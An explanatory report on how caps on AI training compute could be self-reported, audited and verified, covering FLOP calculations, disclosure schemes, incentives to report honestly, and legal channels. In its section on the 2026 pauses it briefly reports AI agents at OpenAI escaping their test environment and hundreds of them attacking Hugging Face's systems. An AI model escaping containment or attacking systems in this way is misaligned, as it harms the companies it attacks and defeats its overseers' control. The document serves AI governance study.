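# Self-monitoring and verification of compute caps on AI training

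## Caps on training compute and what verifying one requires

A compute cap is an upper limit on how much computation an AI developer may use. It can apply to one training run, to all of a company's research, or to the total stock of chips that a company or country controls. Proponents want to slow the development of more capable AI systems or stop it at a chosen level. A developer that secretly exceeds the cap may gain an advantage over those that comply, so almost every proposal includes a way to verify compliance.

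The idea of capping training compute predates the current debate. In *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The question became current on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". According to Reuters, they asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI systems reach a given level of capability. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison's blog (2026), including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

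Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, not a slowdown now. Those means are still undecided. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the proposals as countless and treats limits on companies' inputs and methods, including compute, as the most representative form of pacing so far.

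### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model takes an enormous number of them because the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) to fit data. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second.

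Most proposals use Nvidia's H100 chip as the measuring stick and convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. For 100,000 H100s that gives

$$100{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

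At this rate, a run reaches 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or just under seven hours, and 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

For a sense of scale, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The same arithmetic for several sizes of cluster:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
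|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 17,000 (1% of OpenAI's estimated capacity) | 41 hours | 17 days | 170 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1.7 million | 25 minutes | 4 hours | 41 hours |

The last row is a bound rather than a forecast, because no company would put its whole fleet on one run. The second row matters more for verification, for reasons explained below.

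### Why compute is the thing to cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that nobody can confidently predict those before training. They use compute as a stand-in because a developer can estimate it in advance.

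It is also easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that set compute apart:

- Outsiders can detect it, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
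- A supplier can exclude someone from it by not handing over the hardware.
- It comes in units that people can measure and report.
- Very few firms make it.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. A compute cap therefore limits capability loosely at best, and the limit gets looser over time unless someone revises the cap.

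### Three kinds of cap

The most detailed proposal for limiting compute per training run is a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need prior approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. The draft cites estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would be strict enough to cover runs of a size that companies had already completed by 2025.

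Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the example of capping AI research and development at 10% of a company's compute. Earlier, about a week after the open letter, *How to pace the US frontier*, from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, had suggested minimum shares for other uses. For example, 70% could go to inference for outside customers (running finished models to answer their requests) and 25% to safety research done in the open, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The reason for capping research as a whole is that, under a rule that only delays training runs, companies can keep improving their methods while they wait, and progress may jump once a run is permitted.

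**A limit on total capacity.** *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that would restrict data centres instead. Heffernan, who attacks the bill in the column *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, writes that it would bar building or upgrading AI data centres, including those with more than 20 megawatts of capacity and equipment for dense server racks or liquid cooling. Freezing capacity in this way restricts ordinary use of AI as much as training.

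Writers tend to discuss all of these caps under one name, but they limit training at very different levels. Under a 10% research cap, a company with OpenAI's estimated capacity could devote 170,000 H100-equivalents to research. At 40% utilisation, that is roughly 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for a single run 2,000 times the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. If the company's fleet doubles, so does the research compute it is allowed, unless the rule fixes an absolute amount.

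### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose a company states that it is under its cap. The statement holds only if three claims are all true:

1. The declared chips are all the chips.
2. The declared uses are the real uses.
3. The uses add up to less than the cap.

Lifland makes nearly the same division, in two parts. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that no other compute is being used outside their view. The addition is worth listing separately because it depends on definitions that someone has to write first.

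How complete the inventory must be depends on the kind of cap. If a company of OpenAI's estimated size left 1% of its chips out of its declaration, those 17,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in under two days, so a per-run cap at that level needs a nearly perfect inventory. Scher and colleagues therefore want no group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. As the table shows, a cluster of that size would need about five years to reach their ceiling. Under a 10% research cap, omitting the same 1% of chips would move the true research share from 10% to about 11%, which a regulator might well tolerate.

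Even an honest company may be unsure what belongs on the list. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether that capacity counts as the developer's own when the developer and the cloud company share the revenue. The developer may be unable to switch those chips to research, so a cap on research could perhaps leave them out, but a cap on total capacity would have to include them.

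Lifland argues that the chip inventory matters even for rules that aren't about compute. A rule might require a company to wait some months before using a new model internally. The company could break that rule on unmonitored chips, and auditors checking its other chips would find nothing wrong.

An auditor who knows where the chips are must still find out what they are doing, because the same hardware can train a model, run an experiment or answer a customer's question. This matters most for the share rules, which require the auditor to sort every workload (a job that runs on a set of chips) into a category, and some categories are hard to tell apart. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. It would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety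 work, with limited exceptions, so that a company that did secret capabilities research under that label would be giving it to its competitors. Inference for customers is also hard to separate from training, because its outputs can later serve as training data. The group would have companies agree not to train on customer data and not to buy AI-generated data from outside.

Adding up the compute is mostly bookkeeping once the rule has defined its terms, such as what counts as a training run and how to count operations in different number formats. Scher and colleagues include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over settings in a run, as long as the process changes the model's parameters. Their rule uses either the number of operations actually done or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so changing the format cannot shrink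 the total. A cap on the share of compute used for research must also specify a period. If the limit were a yearly average of 10%, a company could use its entire fleet for research for five weeks and then stop, which proponents of a 10% cap probably don't intend.

A cap on total capacity avoids most of this, because only the inventory matters. A production moratorium appeals to Barnett and colleagues partly because they think rival states could easily check for themselves that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips. Their ratings of technical readiness also suggest that capacity is easier to verify. They see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, or applying some controls at the level of a whole data centre. They give monitoring through the chips' own hardware or through software their lowest rating, reserved for methods without even a working prototype.

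### Who does the checking

*Self-reporting* means that a company measures its own compute and reports the result. *Self-monitoring* means that the parties bound by a cap watch one another, or jointly appoint and pay the monitors, without an outside authority. *Third-party verification* means that someone not bound by the cap, such as an independent auditor or a government inspector, checks compliance.

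The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. By that definition, a self-report can be used in verification but does not count as verification on its own. The Board likewise holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

Research on shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems has studied self-monitoring in which users watch each other, rather than each user watching itself. A farmer who catches a neighbour taking too much water gets more water as a result, but a company that adds up its own FLOP has no comparable reason to find a violation. So even if mutual monitoring works among farmers, that isn't evidence that company self-reports are reliable. The nearest equivalent in AI would be OpenAI, Anthropic and Google inspecting one another's data centres, or jointly funding an inspectorate that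 reports to all of them.

Whether a check counts as self-monitoring or third-party verification also depends on whom the limit binds. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted is between states, and it requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22 FLOP. This is self-monitoring between the two governments, but third-party verification for the company that owns the data centre.

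### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding cap on training compute appears to be in force in any country. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet. In the United States, the main arrangement is an accord that the heads of the large AI companies signed with President Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and centred on measures such as internal and external auditors who assess safety. Trump calls the approach "self-policing", which blurs the distinctions above because internal auditing is a form of self-reporting, external auditing is done by a third party, and neither involves rivals watching each other. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December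 to hire external safety auditors, but this order does not limit compute.

The closest thing to a statutory cap is another Sanders bill, from September, with a companion in the House. It would pause all training and modification of AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department is staffed and has issued safety rules. Heffernan reports that Congress had held no hearing or vote on it by early November, and Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were in committee. Hashim and colleagues consider three newer proposals more substantial. These would have a regulator evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, so they would limit what a model can do rather than the computation used to train it.

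Compute thresholds do exist in law. EA Crux Project's *Compute (AI Capabilities)*, an unsigned compilation, lists reporting thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for the European Union and 10^26 for the United States. The American figure comes from a 2023 executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. A developer that crosses the European threshold may continue training but takes on extra duties, such as notifying the European Commission. Under the Sanders bill, the developer would have to stop training at the same number. Both kinds of rule need revision as chips and algorithms improve, a problem that LawAI, a legal research institute, raises about compute thresholds in general.

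The difference matters for verification because a company has more to gain from a false report under a cap. Under-reporting compute to stay below a threshold saves it some paperwork and obligations. Doing so under a cap could let it build a model that its rivals are not allowed to build. Even many years of honest reporting under the European rule would therefore be weak evidence that the same companies would report honestly under a cap.

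## How companies count and report their own compute

To show that it keeps to a cap on research compute, a company must reduce a very large number of separate jobs to one percentage. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure so far. The company logs every job, converts its chips to a common unit, sorts the jobs into categories and publishes the resulting split, which an outside auditor then checks. Lifland, who proposes this kind of disclosure as a first step towards pacing, would prefer public reports but considers the audit more essential.

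### From the job log to the published split

The log covers all the compute that the company uses, measured in GPU-hours. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one of them running for an hour.) Every entry records the type of chip and the time window. The rest depends on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Who answers for it | What else the entry records |
|---|---|---|
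| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets, jobs and AI agents that it started, the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | Customer's access key | Model, amount of text, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | Access key | The same, plus any research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Model, amount of text, transcript, which jobs it monitors |

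The links between jobs matter because AI agents can start research jobs themselves. An employee's request to an internal model uses little compute, but the agent handling it may launch an experiment that runs for days. Without a link between the two entries, it would be hard to tell later what the experiment was for. The log can't include transcripts for customers whose contracts require the AI company to keep none of their data.

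The company then converts the GPU-hours to a single unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs, mainly by whether they count as "capabilities" work. Dean and Larsen count anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. The core of the category is experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these.

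Some chips are idle. They may be spares, in new racks that haven't started work, or down for repair. The company estimates this idle share separately.

Dean and Larsen give two hypothetical examples of what a disclosure might look like. In the example of a company that isn't pacing, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. Serving customers takes 21%, but 2 points of that go to traffic that the company later trains on, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. Classifiers that screen for misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. In the example of a company that is pacing, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In a fleet of that size, going from 66% to 20% would move about 780,000 of them to other uses.

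Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the split in a report every two weeks. The report would also explain the method, give the chip-conversion ratios, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use.

Large projects would probably turn up in that sample. If a mislabelled project used 10% of the compute in the category, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws would hit it is

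$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

A project using 1% of the category has only a 26% chance of appearing in any one report, although it would almost certainly appear if it ran through a year of reports. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

### Where an honest report can go wrong

Even an honest company will struggle to separate safety research from capabilities research, since a better way to make a model follow instructions, for example, can also make it more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that the distinction is hard to define crisply, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't gain much capability from the compute on the permitted side. That condition is hard to meet. When AI Futures Project modelled its own proposal, it assumed that spending 25% of compute on openly published safety research would advance capabilities as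 much as spending an extra 5% on capabilities directly, in effect doubling the 5% that its plan leaves for capabilities research.

Counting all mixed research as capabilities work prevents relabelling but could discourage safety research. Under a 20% cap, a safety project that also improves the model would share the capped compute with pure capabilities projects, and a company worried about its rivals might drop the safety project first. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, suggests specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move resources out of those once they pass a threshold. A company would then have less ordinary research to classify, but it would need to judge how far AI had automated each project.

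The way a company converts different chips into a common unit can change its reported compute figures a lot. Chips differ in arithmetic speed, memory and networking, so their relative worth depends on the job. Suppose a company has 100,000 older chips, all doing research, and 100,000 newer ones, all serving customers. If one new chip counts as two old ones, research takes a third of the company's compute. If it counts as four, because the new chips are especially good at inference, research takes a fifth. Both ratios might be defensible, but the company would meet a 20% cap on research only under the second. Publishing the ratios at least lets outsiders redo the calculation. A regulator could go further and set one table of ratios for all companies.

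The idle share affects the percentage too. In the unpaced example, capabilities work is 66% of all compute but 71% of the compute in use, so a rule has to specify which total its percentage is based on. It also matters whether chips reported as idle are really idle, since using that 7% of the fleet for research would increase a 20% research allowance by about a third.

Customer traffic can become training data after a company has reported it. A company may serve a request in March, correctly report it as customer inference, and decide in June to train on the answer. The March report would then be wrong, although nobody lied. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for whether traffic feeds into training, and they count text that the company paraphrases before training on it. The log would presumably also need a procedure for correcting old reports. Even a complete pause on training has this weakness,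 because companies might generate data early and save it for later, as AI Futures Project points out.

Rented compute is harder to count because the company doesn't own the records. The Hindustan Times article *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes bitter rivals cooperating to secure capacity and a broker who found AI servers running in what seemed to be a converted chicken coop. The owners of rented sites like these could supply a second set of records. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that compute providers already have most of the non-confidential data needed to tell whether a job is large-scale training or inference.

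Some outside compute would go uncounted even if everyone reported honestly. Lifland notes that a company could use a competitor's publicly available model for its own AI research. The competitor would log that work as serving a customer, and the company doing the research would have no chips of its own to report for it. Neither report would show the work as capabilities research unless the rules required companies to declare such purchases.

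Dean and Larsen call external compute and misclassified research two of the problems that worry them most, partly because neither requires explicit deception. Staff with a target to meet can resolve one unclear case after another in the company's favour. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to include an explicit claim that the company isn't using either route. They don't think their baseline method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

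### When a company has reason to tell the truth

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when someone who has broken a rule will admit it. In their model, an authority examines each party with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $s$ on anyone it finds in breach. A party that admits the breach pays $r$ instead, and the authority doesn't examine it. Staying silent costs $p \times s$ on average, so a party that cares only about average costs will confess if

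$$r \le p \times s$$

Suppose a company under a compute cap has a 20% chance of being examined, and the penalty for a concealed breach is $1 billion. (These figures are invented.) The expected penalty for concealing a breach is then $200 million, so the company will report it if the penalty for a reported breach is $200 million or less. If that penalty is $300 million, the company will conceal the breach.

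How well audits deter lying depends only on the audit rate multiplied by the penalty. A 10% chance of a $2 billion penalty deters as much as a 20% chance of a $1 billion penalty, and needs half as many audits. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set the penalty for lying as high as possible, limited by the party's wealth.

A company can report truthfully and still exceed the cap. If it expected to gain $300 million from doing so, it would exceed the cap, report it, pay the $200 million penalty and keep $100 million. This is acceptable in the model, where the penalty works like a tax on harm and some breaches do society more good than harm. But supporters of a compute cap usually want to prevent breaches altogether. To deter a company that stood to gain $5 billion, the penalty at a 20% audit rate would have to exceed $25 billion.

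Self-reporting saves money because the authority doesn't need to examine those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell give the saving per party as $[1 - F(ps)]\,p\,c$, where $1 - F(ps)$ is the share of parties that break the rule, $p$ is the probability of examination, and $c$ is the cost of one examination. Suppose ten companies are subject to a cap, three exceed it, and an examination costs $10 million. Without self-reporting, the authority examines each company with 20% probability, at an average total cost of $20 million. If the three violators report themselves, it examines only the other seven at that rate, and the average total cost falls to $14 million.

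This also means that the authority should look hardest at the companies with the cleanest reports. Kaplow and Shavell show this in a second version of the model, where breaches differ in severity. If $\bar r$ is the largest penalty for an admitted breach and $r_i$ the penalty for the breach that a company reports, the best examination rate is

$$p_i = \frac{\bar r - r_i}{s - r_i}$$

With the earlier $1 billion maximum, that gives:

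| What the company reports | Penalty on reporting | Chance of examination |
|---|---|---|
| Within the cap | None | 20% |
| Slightly over | $100 million | 11% |
| Far over | $200 million | 0% |

A company that is far over the cap can't save anything by admitting only a small excess. It would pay $100 million immediately and face a one-in-nine chance of paying another $900 million, for an expected total of $200 million.

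Examiners' mistakes weaken these incentives. If examiners miss half of the breaches they examine, the expected penalty for concealment falls from $200 million to $100 million, and the penalty for confessing has to fall too. If they also wrongly find a breach at 10% of the compliant companies they examine, a compliant company expects to lose $20 million, and the advantage of complying shrinks to $80 million. Both kinds of mistake seem likely when the dispute is over whether a project was safety research.

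The incentive to report carries over to AI companies, but the saving is a weak argument for relying on reports. Six million dollars is trivial next to the cost of a large training run. Kaplow and Shavell also note that self-reporting may save nothing where enforcers have to watch everyone anyway. In their example, police would still need to be at the roadside if a few drivers announced in advance that they were going to speed. Auditors working permanently inside a handful of AI companies would be in much the same position. For a compute cap, a report seems more useful as a precise statement for which someone can later hold the company liable.

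Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people report falsely or not at all. The reward for confessing may be too small. People may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know it uses a regulated chemical. Others have good reason to think that nobody will find out. The second explanation could apply to an AI company's mixed research, and the third to its rented compute.

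### What gives a report legal force

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the frontier AI framework that each large developer must write under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These companies already have to count compute per model, but SB 53 doesn't require them to report how they divide it among uses. Compute use isn't among the ten topics that a framework must cover, which include cybersecurity and the assessment of catastrophic risks.

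A company would therefore have to add compute reporting voluntarily. Once it had, the law would require it to follow its own framework and forbid materially false or misleading statements about whether it did. A false compute split would probably fall under that ban, but there are several ways out:

- The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would protect most honest mistakes and perhaps a good deal of convenient classification.
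- The company may redact trade secrets, although it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years.
- It can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nothing in these provisions stops it from dropping a promise that it made voluntarily.

SB 53's penalty is also very small. The state's Attorney General enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and a California Legislature bill analysis records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. In 2025, $1 million bought about 32 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. Even if a court treated each of a year's 26 reports as a separate violation, the $26 million total would be far too low to matter to a company that expected hundreds of millions from cheating. SB 53 is useful for getting a report into a legal document,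 but its penalties are much smaller than those in the Kaplow and Shavell example.

Dean and Larsen therefore want to move the reports to a channel that carries legal liability as soon as possible, and mention financial disclosures as one option. A false figure there could expose a company to claims from investors as well as the state. Investors may not be good enforcers, though, because secret research harms competitors and the public first, and shareholders may profit from it until it is discovered. Still, Dean and Larsen expect any such requirement to lead to a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false. It would do less about executives who lie, or about a group of employees who hide work from their leadership.

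Direct regulation could require companies to report their compute use and set penalties that match the stakes, and those penalties don't have to be fines. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The department treats a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator, and existing providers that don't get a licence within 90 days risk losing access to future chips. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule. A compute cap could also treat refusal to answer as a possible violation and withhold chips as a penalty, which may hurt an AI company more than a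 fine would. A strict per-run cap would need a lower threshold, because 760 H100s at 40% utilisation can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days.

The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September has none of this force. In its central sentence, the companies state that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former government negotiator of national-security agreements with companies, points out that nobody could ever prove such a sentence false. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards.

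### The pauses of August and September 2026

No company has yet reported under a compute cap, but two have publicly reported restraint. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores given to its attempts), slowed other development and paused work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August described a more limited, two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, while its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the same events as a pause of "a few weeks" in the company's biggest training run.

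Anthropic's post of 31 August, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", reported a narrower stop, in which the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, and would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

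These statements describe activities but don't give amounts of compute. A company that stops one kind of training can use the same chips for other experiments, so the share going to capabilities research may have fallen a lot or hardly at all. Fortnightly disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose would have shown how much it fell, although a two-week pause that spanned two reporting periods would have appeared as a smaller dip in each.

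No outsider appears to have published confirmation that the training stopped. The outsiders who got access were testing safety instead. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pauses probably happened, since many employees would have noticed otherwise. But the companies chose what to stop and for how long, so their statements, like reports under the European threshold, are weak evidence of how honestly they would report under a cap.

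Each company also acted alone. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint commitment to slow down could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which US antitrust law may forbid. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to give independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access to their internal systems and training processes, similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could have checked whether the training runs had stopped.

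## How auditors and rivals check a company's report

An auditor must check that the log behind a compute report is complete and that the company has labelled the jobs in it correctly. Automatic tools can't yet do this alone. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on other means, such as inspectors and satellites. If the data centres stay on, an audit has to rely largely on paperwork and people.

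### Checking the log

Two weeks contain 336 hours, so a company with one million H100-equivalents has 336 million chip-hours to account for in each fortnightly report. If its log adds up to only 316 million, including idle time, then 20 million are missing, which is about what 60,000 chips would supply in two weeks. The auditor should also check the figure of one million chips against chip sellers' invoices, delivery records, leases and the records of cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies act as record keepers and verifiers for regulators.

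Electricity bills give a rougher check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 60,000 of them running at full power would use about 42 megawatts before cooling. An auditor would notice that much at a site the company had reported as idle, but could easily miss it if it were spread across a fleet that draws 700 megawatts, because the auditor wouldn't know exactly how heavily the other chips were being used.

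A bill also can't show what kind of work the chips did, but finer electrical measurements might. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU and could tell training from inference and idling almost every time. However, the method first needs a recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training, so an auditor would want to supervise the recording.

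To check the labels, the auditor reads the code for a sample of jobs and compares it with the category the company chose. AI Futures Project wants auditors to have the same access as privileged employees, so they can confirm that "customer" inference serves customers and that the company isn't training on the results. It also describes an alternative to making companies publish their safety research, in which auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the company would gain by building any capabilities findings into its best models. That gain seems very hard to estimate from outside the company.

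An auditor needs a large sample to catch small violations. To have a 95% chance of sampling work that uses 1% of the compute, the auditor must draw about 300 jobs, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute use. For work that uses 0.1%, the auditor must draw about 3,000. Big training runs are easier to check because a million chips can run at most 1,000 jobs of 1,000 chips at the same time, so the auditor could look at all of them.

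Outside investigators have already struggled with the volume of a company's records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated significantly below human researchers in judgement and reliability. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

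A compute auditor would probably also have to use AI to check the company's classifications, which were themselves made partly with AI. If both sides use similar models, the results may agree only because the models make the same mistakes, so people need to read at least part of the sample.

### What employees know

Staff may know about violations that don't show up in the code. AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblower interviews and protections could be enough to verify how a company divides its compute if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties, though the group would still prefer to have auditors inside the company.

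How well this works depends on how many people know. Suppose that each of them has a 2% chance per year of telling an auditor, independently of the others (an invented figure). If 200 people know about a violation, the chance that at least one talks is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%$$

If ten people know, the chance that at least one of them blows the whistle is 18%. Whistleblowers are therefore more useful against a large secret training run than against a small team that mislabels its experiments. They will also become less useful as AI agents take over more of the research, because fewer people will need to know.

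The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but fear of dismissal would make all of them less likely to talk. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, thezvi sees a potential chilling effect. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at large developers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training jobs may not qualify.

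### Why most ways of slowing AI need this audit

Lifland argues that verified compute disclosures are crucial to nearly every pacing proposal short of switching the chips off. He thinks a government would therefore usually still need these intrusive checks even if it chose a rule that doesn't mention compute.

He starts by arguing that enforcing even a rule about safeguards requires a way to restrict AI research at companies that haven't installed them. If the rule requires a company to monitor its AI agents and the company doesn't, the regulator must be able to stop its large training runs until it does, including any on chips that nobody is watching.

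A rule that makes companies wait before they use a new model internally would be hard to verify even if every chip were monitored. An auditor would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, check that no internal job runs the restricted model, and check that no customer is using the model to do research and passing the results back to the company. These checks would involve most of the work of a compute audit.

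Lifland adds that if a rule delays only training runs, China could steal the methods that companies develop while they wait. Slowing the research itself would leave less to steal, but a regulator can verify such a slowdown only by looking at how the company allocates its compute.

The argument is convincing for rules about what happens inside a company. It is weaker for rules that apply when a company releases a model, since a regulator can test a finished model without knowing how many chips its developer owns. Lifland would presumably answer that a dangerous model can do harm before its release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. He rates his confidence as medium, and for some rules he claims only that the audit is "highly desirable". Showing that an audit is necessary also doesn't establish how accurate it must be.

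### What a 6% error would allow

Dean and Larsen estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. Their analysis lists at least seven attacks on the basic method, so the estimate has to account for many ways of cheating. The figure comes from reasoning about a proposed system, and nobody has yet measured the error by running the audit at a company with something to hide.

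Take 6% to mean six percentage points of all the company's compute. For a company with one million H100-equivalents, that is 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they could perform the following amount of computation in the two weeks that one report covers:

$$60{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 1{,}209{,}600 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

Whether that matters depends on the cap. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing cuts the capabilities share from 66% to 20%. If the true figure after the cut were 26%, the company would have made 87% of the promised reduction. A government that mainly wants to slow AI progress could accept that. Competitors might not, because the cheating company would have 30% more compute for capabilities research than one that kept to the limit. Under a 5% cap, like the one implied by AI Futures Project's example, the same six-point error would let a company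 use more than twice its allowance.

An error of this size would defeat a low cap on single training runs. The 60,000 chips could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 hours and could complete about 29 such runs before the next report was due. To stop a company of this size from reaching 10^24 FLOP on unaccounted chips within a year, the auditor could miss no more than about 79 H100-equivalents, an error of 0.008%, which is roughly 750 times smaller than Dean and Larsen's estimate.

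The type of error matters too, and a regulator can't determine it from the percentage alone. If the 6% consists of many small experiments that the company has called safety research, those chips are in the log, and an auditor who looks at every big job would notice a large run among them. If it consists of chips the auditor can't see, a large run on them wouldn't appear in the log.

Auditors can measure some of the error in their audit. Suppose human experts independently re-examine 300 jobs, drawn in proportion to compute, and reject the company's label for 18 of them. The estimated classification error is then 6%, plus or minus roughly 3 percentage points. The true error could be higher, because this estimate counts only mistakes experts can recognise in jobs they can see.

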